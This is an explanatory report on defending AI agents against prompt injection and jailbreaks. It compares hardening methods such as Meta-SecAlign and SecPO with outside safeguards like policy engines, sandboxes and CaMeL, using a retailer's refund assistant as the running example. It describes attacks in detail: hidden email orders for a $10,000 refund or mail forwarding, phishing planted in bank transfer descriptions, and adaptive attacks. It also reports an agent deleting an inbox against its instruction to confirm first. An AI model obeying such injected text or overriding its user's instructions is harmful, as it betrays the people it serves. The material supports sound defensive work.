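# Choosing between a general-purpose and a security-hardened AI model: users, adversaries and the cost of failure

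## What is being chosen, and which attacks matter

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Organisations now connect these models to email accounts, databases and payment systems, where the model's output triggers real actions, so they have to decide how to prevent harmful ones. They can choose a model that its developer has trained to resist attack, use an ordinary model and block harmful actions with controls outside the model, do both, or do neither. The right choice depends on who uses the system, whether anyone hostile can put text in front of the model, and how much harm a failure would do.

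A retailer might run an assistant on its customer-service mailbox. Support staff give it tasks, such as working through the morning's complaints, and it reads the mail, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds. This assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as write. The word has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US government, but descriptions agree on the parts. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. This report calls that software the agent framework, though other writers call it a harness or an orchestrator.

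Suppose a customer emails to say that a $149 coffee machine arrived broken. The framework builds the model's input from the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the staff member's request, a list of available tools and the email. The model answers with a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The framework reads the line, runs the refund with the retailer's credentials, and adds the result to the input for the next round. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the same loop formally and point out that the controlling software determines which actions are possible.

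Permissions determine which mailboxes the assistant can open with those credentials and how large a refund the payment system will accept from it. The model never acts on the payment system directly. Ordinary software always processes its output first, which makes protection outside the model possible.

### Two options, four arrangements

A general-purpose model is a language model trained for broad usefulness and chosen for its ability, though its developer may also have built in considerable resistance to attack. *ClawGuard* (2026) ran three collections of attacks that hide commands in web pages and other content, and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them with no added defence, while three less capable models resisted more than 92%. The same models did much worse when the attack arrived inside a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions that extends an agent) or through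 an outside server that supplies tools. *ClawGuard* proposes a protection against those last two kinds of attack, so there was an incentive to find them, but the results still suggest that a perfect score on some attacks does not make a model immune to others.

A security-hardened model has had further training to keep following its legitimate instructions under attack. One example is Meta-SecAlign, a set of openly released models that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained on simulated attacks (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025). People also use "security model" for models specialised in cyber defence, which scan code for vulnerabilities or analyse malware. A model that is good at this work may still follow instructions in a malicious email. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats such defensive work as a separate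 use of agents.

The alternative to hardening is an execution-layer safeguard, a control outside the model that checks, limits or blocks an action before it takes effect. For the retailer, the simplest one is a rule in the payment software that caps each refund at the value of the order.

The retailer can decide on the model and the safeguard separately, so it has four possible arrangements. The table shows how each handles the same attack, an email with hidden text that orders a $10,000 refund on the $149 coffee machine.

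| Arrangement | What happens to the hidden order |
|---|---|
| Neither | The general-purpose model may disregard it. If the model complies, the money leaves. |
| Safeguard only | The model may comply, but the payment software rejects the refund. A false claim for $149 would still pass. |
| Hardened model only | The model is more likely to disregard it. If the model complies, the money leaves. |
| Both | The attacker has to get past the training, and can then obtain $149 at most. |

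Some experimental evidence supports treating the two decisions as separate. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tested 15 combinations of agent platform and model, with 406 tests on each. Whichever model was running, malicious plugins succeeded every time on every platform without added protection and failed every time on SeClaw, a platform with built-in security controls. A different model would not have stopped the successful attacks, because the failure lay in the software that loads plugins.

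The two decisions still affect each other's results. In another category of attack on SeClaw, one model scored 0.03 for security and another 0.91. The controls had removed the easy attacks and introduced structured tools that take some judgement to use safely, and the models differed greatly in that judgement. A safeguard that works well with one model may therefore work poorly with its replacement.

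### Three sources of harm

Harm can start with the user, with something the model reads, or with the model alone.

In a direct attack, the user tries to make the model break its rules. In the retailer's case, a support worker tells the assistant to refund $10,000 on a friend's $149 order. If the retailer opens the assistant to the public through a chat window, any customer can try the same. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration of this attack, in which the customer also orders the agent to run code that would expose secret keys. Google's design assumes that the model may follow such orders, and enforces the transaction limit outside the model.

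Direct attacks include jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to drop its restrictions. Reports of jailbreaks may be unreliable. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* traced two viral stories to screenshots that the companies or people close to them consider fake. The stories claimed that customers had turned restaurant chatbots into free programming assistants. The article also reported that users did get past the restrictions on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, between late 2025 and early 2026, and that in one case Rufus listed places to get dangerous chemicals.

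In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker hides instructions in content the model reads for the user. For example, a stranger emails a complaint containing an invisible instruction to forward the day's mail to an outside address, and a support worker asks the assistant to deal with the complaint. The attacker needs only an email address to write to, not an account or access to the system. Recruitment software has the same weakness, because a candidate can use a hidden line in a CV to tell the model to approve them for interview.

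Journalists and vendors often call both kinds of attack "prompt injection", which can easily mislead buyers. Chen and colleagues assume an honest user and exclude malicious users and jailbreaks from their scope. Their models may be well protected against the stranger's email, but their test results don't show how well the models resist the dishonest support worker. A buyer offered a model "hardened against prompt injection" should ask which of the two attacks the developer trained and tested it on.

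A model can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. For example, an honest worker asks for refunds on "all late orders and all damaged orders", meaning only orders that were both, and the assistant refunds every order that was either. Anthropic gives a similar example with deleted emails, and another in which an agent without email access finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In each case, the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal its user set. Anthropic argues that NIST's published frameworks have no category for such harm, although NIST's request for information had already listed harmful behaviour by "uncompromised models" among the risks.

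One such case became public in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that she told followers she then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". The OECD incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost and that she could not stop the agent remotely and had to intervene in person. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the size of the inbox had triggered context compaction, in which the framework compresses a long session to make room for more. This is her own explanation, given after the fact. If she is right, there was no attack, and the rule she relied on existed only as text in the model's input.

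Training a model to resist hostile instructions has no obvious effect on the mistaken refunds, since nobody gave a hostile instruction. A cap on refunds works the same way whatever led to the request, but it covers only what its designer thought to limit, so it does nothing about forwarded mail. NIST also lists models with deliberately planted backdoors. The retailer has to decide whether it trusts the supplier on this before comparing the two options.

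### Why instructions and data mix

Conventional software has largely solved SQL injection, a problem that resembles indirect prompt injection. If a website pastes a visitor's entry into a database command, a visitor who types database code can get the database to run it. The fix is to send the command and the entry separately, so the database cannot treat the entry as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for language models. The model receives the system prompt, the worker's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from all of them, with no equivalent of the database's distinction between a command and an entry.

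Frameworks tag each passage with a role such as "user" or "tool", and some add a provenance label, which records where the content came from and whether to trust it. These marks help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they are not a hard boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests a reason. It measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that this depends more on how the passage sounds than on its label. A command in a web page takes effect because it reads like something a user would write. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this confusion was stronger, and the researchers could predict success before the model had produced a single token. This may also be why *ClawGuard* found attacks through skills and tools so effective, since the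 harmful step there reads like part of the tool's normal procedure.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found that better or larger models did not separate instructions from data more strongly, and conjectured that scale alone would not fix this. The paper concedes that its test was imperfect because it placed the "data" in the user's message, which models learn to obey. Current models resist plain injections much better than that result might suggest, but *ClawGuard* attributes this to safety training, which is consistent with the conjecture.

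Researchers have also tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) apply a rotation to the numbers that represent each data token, so the same word has a different internal form in an instruction than in an email. They report clearer separation and better resistance to injection without a loss of performance. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a retailer that rents a model from a provider cannot add it.

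David C doubts that anyone will close the gap completely. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without its privileges can talk it into using them. He endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this would stop the retailer's assistant from issuing refunds, because a stranger who writes in has no right to issue them. The retailer must either give up part of what it wanted from the assistant or accept some remaining risk. David C accepts this trade-off too, and says that where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

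### Three conditions that vary independently

Users are known when the organisation can identify each person who gives the model instructions and hold them to account, usually through a login. An environment is adversarial when someone hostile can get text to the model, either as a user or through content the model reads. Stakes are high when a single failure does serious harm or cannot be undone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) grades deployments only by whether their failures can be undone. Its top tier is for systems whose failures are irreversible, such as those in healthcare or critical infrastructure. Managing financial accounts is one tier lower, because failures there are significant but recoverable, and scheduling is lower still.

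A deployment can meet any combination of the three. The most common mistake is probably to assume that the environment is safe because the users are known. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test showing that an attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show the customer a convincing phishing message. The report comes from a security firm describing its own work for a client, and the firm does not claim that criminals had used the method. Even so, the test shows that requiring every user to log in does not screen the text that strangers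 write.

Known users may also be dishonest, like the support worker who wants to favour a friend. Conversely, a company may not know who is using a shared terminal on a factory floor, but no outsider can reach it and it only answers questions about the canteen menu. Yue's inbox had one known user and, by her account, no attacker, yet the loss was serious. Anyone with a browser can try to trick a public chatbot that gives out opening hours, but they could do very little harm.

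Advice that sorts deployments into types tends not to account for those that fit more than one. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of defences against jailbreaks, recommends light rule-based checks for general-purpose assistants, more conservative self-checking where the stakes are high, and slower, more expensive methods for adversarial environments. A bank assistant that can move money fits both of the last two categories.

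Every user of the retailer's assistant has a login, but the assistant also receives mail from anyone, so its environment is adversarial. The stakes depend largely on the assistant's permissions. Refunds are capped at the value of each order, so one bad refund costs $149. If the retailer lifts the cap, the stakes rise even though the users and the senders of the mail stay the same.

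## What training against attacks buys and costs

Strangers can write to the retailer's assistant, so the case for a hardened model depends on two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal in a given test, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly. Hardening is worth having if it greatly reduces the attack success rate and reduces utility very little. Meta-SecAlign is a useful example because its developers published the method, the models and the tests.

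### How the training works

Meta-SecAlign starts from a finished model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a short time. The first step is to give untrusted text its own message role. The retailer's standing instructions go into the "system" role, the support worker's request into the "user" role, and the customer's email into a new role called "input". The software that assembles these messages has to prevent text in the email from ending the "input" role and starting another. An attacker can still type something that resembles a role marker. The new role also has no meaning to the model until the model is trained on it.

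For that training, Chen and colleagues built 19,157 simulated attacks from a public collection of everyday instructions. One item in the collection asks for a recipe and supplies the word "omelette" as data. The researchers added an instruction from another item to the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. In a tenth of the cases, they also inserted a fake answer to the original request, so that the added instruction looked like the next turn of the conversation.

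They then attach two answers to each attacked input. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is a few sentences about yoga. StruQ, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, used only the preferred answer and trained the model to make it as probable as possible. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) reported that automatically optimised attacks still beat StruQ more than half the time. They suspected this was because the model had never seen what to avoid. SecAlign therefore added the rejected answer and trained on the pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers more often use to fit models to human tastes. Nobody has to rate the answers, since the preferred one always follows the trusted text.

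Meta-SecAlign keeps this method. For each example, training tries to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the attacked input, y⁺ is the preferred answer (the recipe) and y⁻ is the rejected one (the yoga answer). π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y for input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The first fraction grows as training makes the recipe more probable than it was under the original model, and the second does the same for the yoga answer. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how closely training keeps the model to the original, with larger values keeping it closer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when training has shifted the model towards the yoga answer, and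 it approaches zero when the shift is strongly towards the recipe.

Before training, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the recipe's probability and halves the yoga answer's, the loss falls to about 0.63.

### The failure that led to two repairs

The SecAlign researchers reported that their models stayed about as useful as before. The Meta-SecAlign team applied the method to larger models, tested them on agent tasks, and found a large loss of usefulness. One of their tests was AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office accounts, and 949 attack cases that pair those tasks with hidden instructions. On this test, SecAlign cut the utility of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attack success rate also fell to zero, but an agent that completes so few tasks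 is also less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

SecAlign's main fault was that it always placed its simulated attacks at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked for a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, a model trained this way returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, so ignoring the last instruction no longer works as a shortcut.

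The second repair changes the source of the training answers. SecAlign took them from an old dataset that an early OpenAI model had written, so training also pulled the new model towards an outdated style. In Meta-SecAlign, the original model writes the preferred answer from the input without the attack and the rejected answer from the injected question alone.

Either repair alone left Llama's utility at 15.5%, while the two together raised it to 84.5%. Using answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, instead of Llama's own gave a utility of only 57.7%. It also weakened the defence on SEP, a test of 9,160 texts that each contain a hidden instruction to put a telltale word into the answer. Attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time with GPT-5's answers, against 4.0% with Llama's own. An organisation that hardens a model itself could easily make a mistake of this kind, and would notice it only by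 testing the model on ordinary work as well as attacks.

### What Meta-SecAlign achieved

The table gives results that Chen and colleagues reported for Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. It lists static and adaptive attacks separately. The attacker fixes a static attack in advance, without regard to the defence, but revises an adaptive attack against the defence until one works or the budget runs out. The AlpacaFarm test uses 208 texts, each with a hidden order to print "Hacked".

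| Model and test | Measure | Original model | After Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | Static attack success | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | Utility | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AlpacaFarm | Static attack success | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AlpacaFarm | Adaptive attack success | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The training reduces utility only slightly. Qwen completed two fewer tasks out of 97. Llama's utility on AgentDojo rose, because the original model often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the training happened to remove both faults. The researchers could not explain why. None of the other models they trained improved on AgentDojo, so Llama's gain should not be credited to hardening in general.

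The AgentDojo figures also depend partly on the framework, which repeated the user's request after each tool result. Without that reminder, attack success rose from 14.7% to 23.0% on the original Llama and from 1.9% to 2.3% on the hardened one. A deployer who wants the published protection should therefore copy the framework's settings as well as use the model.

The adaptive result is much less encouraging. The adaptive attack uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes the hidden order work, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Outsiders don't have a copy of a closed model, but anyone can download Meta-SecAlign. An attacker who learns that the retailer uses it can prepare the attack on their own copy. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecPO* that a simple filter could catch such strings because they are unreadable.

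Other adaptive attacks produce normal prose and need only the ability to query the model. In the SecPO tests, one of these was given up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 78.8% of them against Qwen with Meta-SecAlign, and in 81.3% against the original Qwen. The training had cut the success rate of static attacks on the same benchmark to 2.2%, but it gave almost no protection from a persistent attacker.

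### Stronger training

SecPO corrects two weaknesses that its developers saw in Meta-SecAlign. The first is that the loss keeps the new model close to the original on attacked inputs, where the original behaves badly. SecPO's only change to the loss is to compute π₀ from the input without the attack, so training compares the new model with how the original would have answered without the attack. This gives more weight to examples in which the injection swayed the original model most.

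Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was that it was trained on crude attacks. For each SecPO training example, a second language model proposes eight injections, the model being defended responds to them, and a third model scores how far each one succeeded. After 30 rounds of this, SecPO trains the defended model on the best of the 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers saved the attacks and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B.

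With SecPO, the persistent attacker succeeded in seven of the 80 AgentDojo cases (8.8%), and utility was 90.7%, slightly above the original model's. A separate comparison on SEP suggests that the stronger training attacks and the new loss both helped. Adaptive attacks succeeded 93.7% of the time with Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% after training on the stronger attacks, and 13.3% after the researchers also changed the loss.

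Some attacks still work, and these tend to look like part of the user's task. In one, a project's documentation claimed that its tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran insecure code. The agent did so and also completed the repair the user had requested. On another benchmark, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

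*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation, which is that DPO scores each answer as a whole, although a model under attack often does what the user asked and then adds what the attacker wanted. SecOPD lets the model write such a mixed answer, then has the frozen original model score every token as though the attack were absent. Training encourages the tokens that belong to the user's task and discourages the attacker's additions. Against PISmith, an attack that trains a separate attacking model for each target, SecOPD cut the success rate on Qwen3.6-27B to 9.0%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

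In the same study, the loss of utility depended on the training method. The researchers also hardened Qwen with reinforcement learning that gave each whole answer a single score. Static attack success on AgentDojo dropped to 0.7%, but utility fell from 92.8% to 82.5%, a loss of about one task in ten. SecOPD kept utility at 90.7%, but 4.7% of the attacks succeeded.

Peng and colleagues mention that SecOPD trains the model to reason as if there were no injection, so its written reasoning contains no sign that it has encountered one. A retailer that planned to catch attacks by monitoring that reasoning would get no warning.

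Strong resistance to one adaptive attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. When Chen and colleagues tested SecOPD for the SecPO paper, the adaptive attack PISmith succeeded 9.0% of the time, but a different adaptive attack succeeded 86.7% of the time.

Even static figures vary between papers. For Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, static attack success on SEP is 6.4% in the original paper, 28.9% in the SecOPD paper and 2.9% in the SecPO paper, although the three teams overlap. The teams judged success by different rules, but that probably doesn't explain the high SecOPD figure, because that team's rule was strict. The separate training runs may have produced noticeably different models. A buyer can compare defences within one of these papers with some confidence, but not across them.

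### What the training assumes

All these methods share Meta-SecAlign's assumption that the user is honest. They also assume that the system correctly identifies untrusted text and puts it in the right role. A retailer could break the second assumption without noticing if a support worker copies a customer's email into the chat box. The framework will probably put the email in the worker's role, and the model will treat any hidden instruction in it as the worker's own.

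Another difficulty is that customers' emails contain instructions the retailer wants the assistant to act on, such as a request to send a replacement to a new address. Meta-SecAlign made Llama better at a related skill, rewriting sentences that contain commands. Llama did this correctly 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% afterwards, because it carried out the commands less often. Deciding which requests in an email to act on is harder. In SecPO, Chen and colleagues treat it as an open problem to make a model follow instructions in the data only when they are consistent with the user's request. They warn that an instruction may be relevant to a task even if the user has not authorised it.

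### Training against hostile users

A model needs different training to withstand attacks from its own users. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI report (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes two methods that developers commonly combine to defend against jailbreaks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples of good behaviour, such as refusals. In reinforcement learning, it responds to malicious requests, and training rewards safe responses.

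This training teaches a model to withhold dangerous content, which would help when a user tries to talk a shopping assistant into naming sources of hazardous chemicals. It does little about a support worker who orders a $10,000 refund for a friend, since refunds aren't harmful in themselves and this one is wrong only because it breaks the retailer's rules.

Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, is meant to address such conflicts. It ranks the sources of instructions, with the system prompt at the top, followed by the application's developer, the user and the results of tools. The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. If the retailer's system prompt limits refunds to the value of the order, that limit overrides the worker's request. The stranger's email arrives as a tool result and ranks below both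 the system prompt and the worker's request, so the same rule covers hostile users and hostile content. The retailer has to write the limit down, however, because the ranking applies only to written instructions.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind. They chose easy tasks that ordinary code could check, such as never revealing a PIN, so that the model could not earn rewards by fooling an AI judge. During training, a second model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model can otherwise learn to refuse whenever it sees a password.

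After training, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time when human attackers adapted their messages to it, up from 63.8%. Its score on hard science questions did not change, but its answers became somewhat less appealing. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical chat requests fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. This is a modest loss for an internal tool, but it might matter more to a company whose product is a chatbot.

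### Narrowing a model to one task

JATMO, short for "Jack of All Trades, Master of One", avoids the problem by taking a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and training it on examples of a single job. The model never learns to follow instructions in general, so it should treat an instruction hidden in the data as more text to process.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this with three small models that they trained to summarise reviews of beauty products. A program generated 72 injections to make the models add a certain word to their summaries and another 72 to make them state the date. Average attack success ranged from 9.7% to 25.0% across the small models and was 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model that the researchers had trained on the same summaries. The injections that got through included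 ones in other languages and ones that mentioned code.

The narrowed models' summaries scored between 0.29 and 0.43 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with reference summaries, while GPT-3.5's scored 0.88. This comparison exaggerates the loss in quality, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries and is far larger than the other models. We therefore can't tell from this study how much JATMO itself reduces quality.

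Narrowing a model suits only jobs that stay the same. The retailer's assistant could not run on a narrowed model because it takes varied requests from staff. A narrowed model could summarise incoming complaints before staff or another system deal with them.

### General-purpose models are hardened too

The developers of leading general-purpose models also train them against attack, so the two categories now overlap. The Meta-SecAlign paper includes results for four closed models. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about the same as the 1.9% against the hardened Llama. The rates were much higher for two older models, GPT-4o (20.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (27.9%). On SEP, attacks succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 4.0% against the hardened Llama. Chen and colleagues offer these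 figures only as reference points, since a closed service may contain other defences that outsiders cannot see.

AgentDojo counts harmful tool calls, while SEP counts changes to what the model writes. Commercial developers may have concentrated on preventing harmful actions. The AgentDojo result matters more for the retailer, whose main worry is a false refund. Recruitment software that reads CVs is closer to the SEP test, because a hidden line in a CV does its damage by changing the assessment, without any tool call.

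Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI has since trained to attack other models while those models trained to resist it and finish their tasks. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions in training each production model since GPT-5.2. The attacks cover direct and indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks, a wider range than SecPO covers. GPT-5.6 is therefore both general-purpose and security-hardened. OpenAI calls it its most robust model against prompt injection, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

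Open hardened models can still match closed ones on some tests. DTaP is a collection of difficult attacks on AI agents. Chen and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B hardened with SecPO and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, and they cite 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in a different agent framework, so the ranking may partly reflect the frameworks.

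Closed models' resistance to attacks may also lead to false blocks, where a defence stops a legitimate request or action. AgentDyn has 60 legitimate tasks in which the agent must change its plan based on what it reads. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The SecPO paper attributes much of the shortfall to excessive refusals, based on a review of the results.

A buyer should therefore ask which attacks a model has faced, whether those attacks were adaptive, and how much ordinary work the model completed with the same settings.

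### What a deployer can obtain

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, note that this kind of training requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a company that rents a closed model cannot do it. The company can still choose a supplier that tests for the right attacks and make sure that its framework passes emails to the model as tool results, so that the built-in training applies. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, but this does not make the model resistant. Suri and McCrae used such a service to train GPT-3.5 on their summaries, and every attack still succeeded.

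The retailer has more choice with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters. It can download a model already hardened with Meta-SecAlign or SecPO. Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version needs four data-centre processors, but a compressed version of Qwen with SecPO runs on a single high-end desktop graphics card, and none of the static attacks on AgentDojo or AgentDyn succeeded against this version. The retailer could also harden a model of its own choice. The SecPO researchers published their optimised attacks, and training Qwen on them took seven hours on eight processors. They trained and tested Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a retailer that needs the reasoning would have to consider SecOPD or test SecPO with reasoning switched on.

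For many buyers, the largest loss of utility will come from switching models. On AgentDyn, Qwen completed 71.7% of the tasks both before and after SecPO, so the hardening did not measurably reduce its utility there. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. A retailer that replaced GPT-5.5 with the hardened Qwen would lose almost 12 percentage points of utility on such work, entirely because Qwen is the less capable model.

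## What a safeguard at the point of action stops and misses

The retailer can avoid that loss by keeping GPT-5.5 and checking each tool call before it takes effect. This check works with any model, including a rented one. Its value depends on how many harmful calls it catches and how many legitimate ones it blocks.

### One tool call and the checks it can meet

Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the day's complaints to an outside address, and the model obeys. It writes a call to the email tool, with the outside address as the recipient and the complaints as attachments.

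Permissions may stop this call even if no one has written a rule about it. If the assistant's account can draft emails but only staff can send them, the complaints stay in the drafts folder. Permissions can also depend on the user, so that each worker's session opens only that worker's cases. The Frontier Model Forum identifies three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. It mentions a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. The retailer's assistant has all three, and would be much less useful without any one of them.

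An allowlist limits the assistant to the items on it. A list of permitted tools doesn't help here, because the assistant needs the email tool for ordinary replies. A list of permitted recipients helps more, but the retailer would have to build it from its order records, since customers change daily. An attacker who buys a coffee machine would then be on the list.

A policy engine is software that checks each call against written rules, which can combine conditions on the tool, the details of the call and the user's role. Under default denial, it refuses any call that no rule permits. The retailer could permit an email only if it goes to the customer whose complaint is open and attaches nothing from another customer's file. This can stop attacks that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks legitimate steps missing from the rules. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) point out in *ToolFence* that a fixed list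 of tools can omit a step the task needs and still allow another tool too broadly.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent's tools run without the organisation's passwords or most of its network. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, reported a test of one in May 2026. The tester used a model that never refused, so only the controls around it could stop an attack. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded 50% to 67% of the time without the sandbox and never with it. But the network limits at first allowed one routine kind of traffic, and the tester could still send data out through it. A sandbox would not stop the retailer's assistant from forwarding complaints, because the assistant has to reach the mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the same example of what sandboxes miss.

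Software can also track untrusted data by recording where each value in a call came from. The forwarding call uses an ordinary tool and format, but its address comes from the text of a stranger's email. A rule can block complaints from being sent to an address with that origin.

The framework can also show the call to a support worker and wait for approval. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of such prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that clicking through them may create only an illusion of oversight. A worker who has approved 200 ordinary replies will probably approve the next one. Approval is more useful when fixed rules already handle routine calls and the prompt shows the address and the attachments.

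### Fixed rules and judgements by a model

Most of these checks can run as fixed rules, which auditors can read and which always give the same result for the same call. A fixed rule can't determine whether a complaint is genuine, so developers also use another model to assess content or proposed actions. That model can take context into account, but it makes mistakes and attackers can fool it. The classifier in Red Hat's test detected the typical wording of injections but passed a plain request to read a protected file and send it to an outside server.

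In ToolFence, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. A malicious email therefore cannot influence that model, though the model may still misread the request. Each permission specifies a tool, the allowed sources for its inputs, and how often the agent may use it. A fixed program checks every call against the list. If the agent needs a step that the list omits, an isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies it. Li and colleagues report that ToolFence cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero for Qwen3-max and reduced utility by 2.0 percentage points.

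### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2025, fixes the agent's whole plan in advance. It builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

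In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. If a support worker asks the assistant to send a returns form to whoever wrote the newest complaint, the program might look like this:

```
complaint = read_newest_complaint()
product   = quarantined_model("Which product is this about?", complaint)
form      = find_returns_form(product)
send_email(to=complaint.sender, attachment=form)
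```

The privileged model writes these lines from the worker's request and the tool descriptions before any software opens the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them. The hidden order to forward the day's complaints reaches only the quarantined model, and the worst that model can do is return a wrong answer about the product. The program has no line that forwards mail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one.

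A fixed plan doesn't protect the details of a call. If the program took the reply address from the body of the email, hidden text could redirect the form. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that takes the call, its details and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for the email tool could deny any message that would send a customer's data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

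The details are only as safe as these policies make them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model takes an email address from untrusted text. The policy requires a trusted subject and body but sets no condition on the address, so the email goes out. That would be reasonable for a reply to a customer, but it would be reckless to leave the bank account on a refund unchecked in the same way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that CaMeL also assumes an honest user. If a support worker asks for a refund to a friend, the plan will pay the friend unless a policy forbids it.

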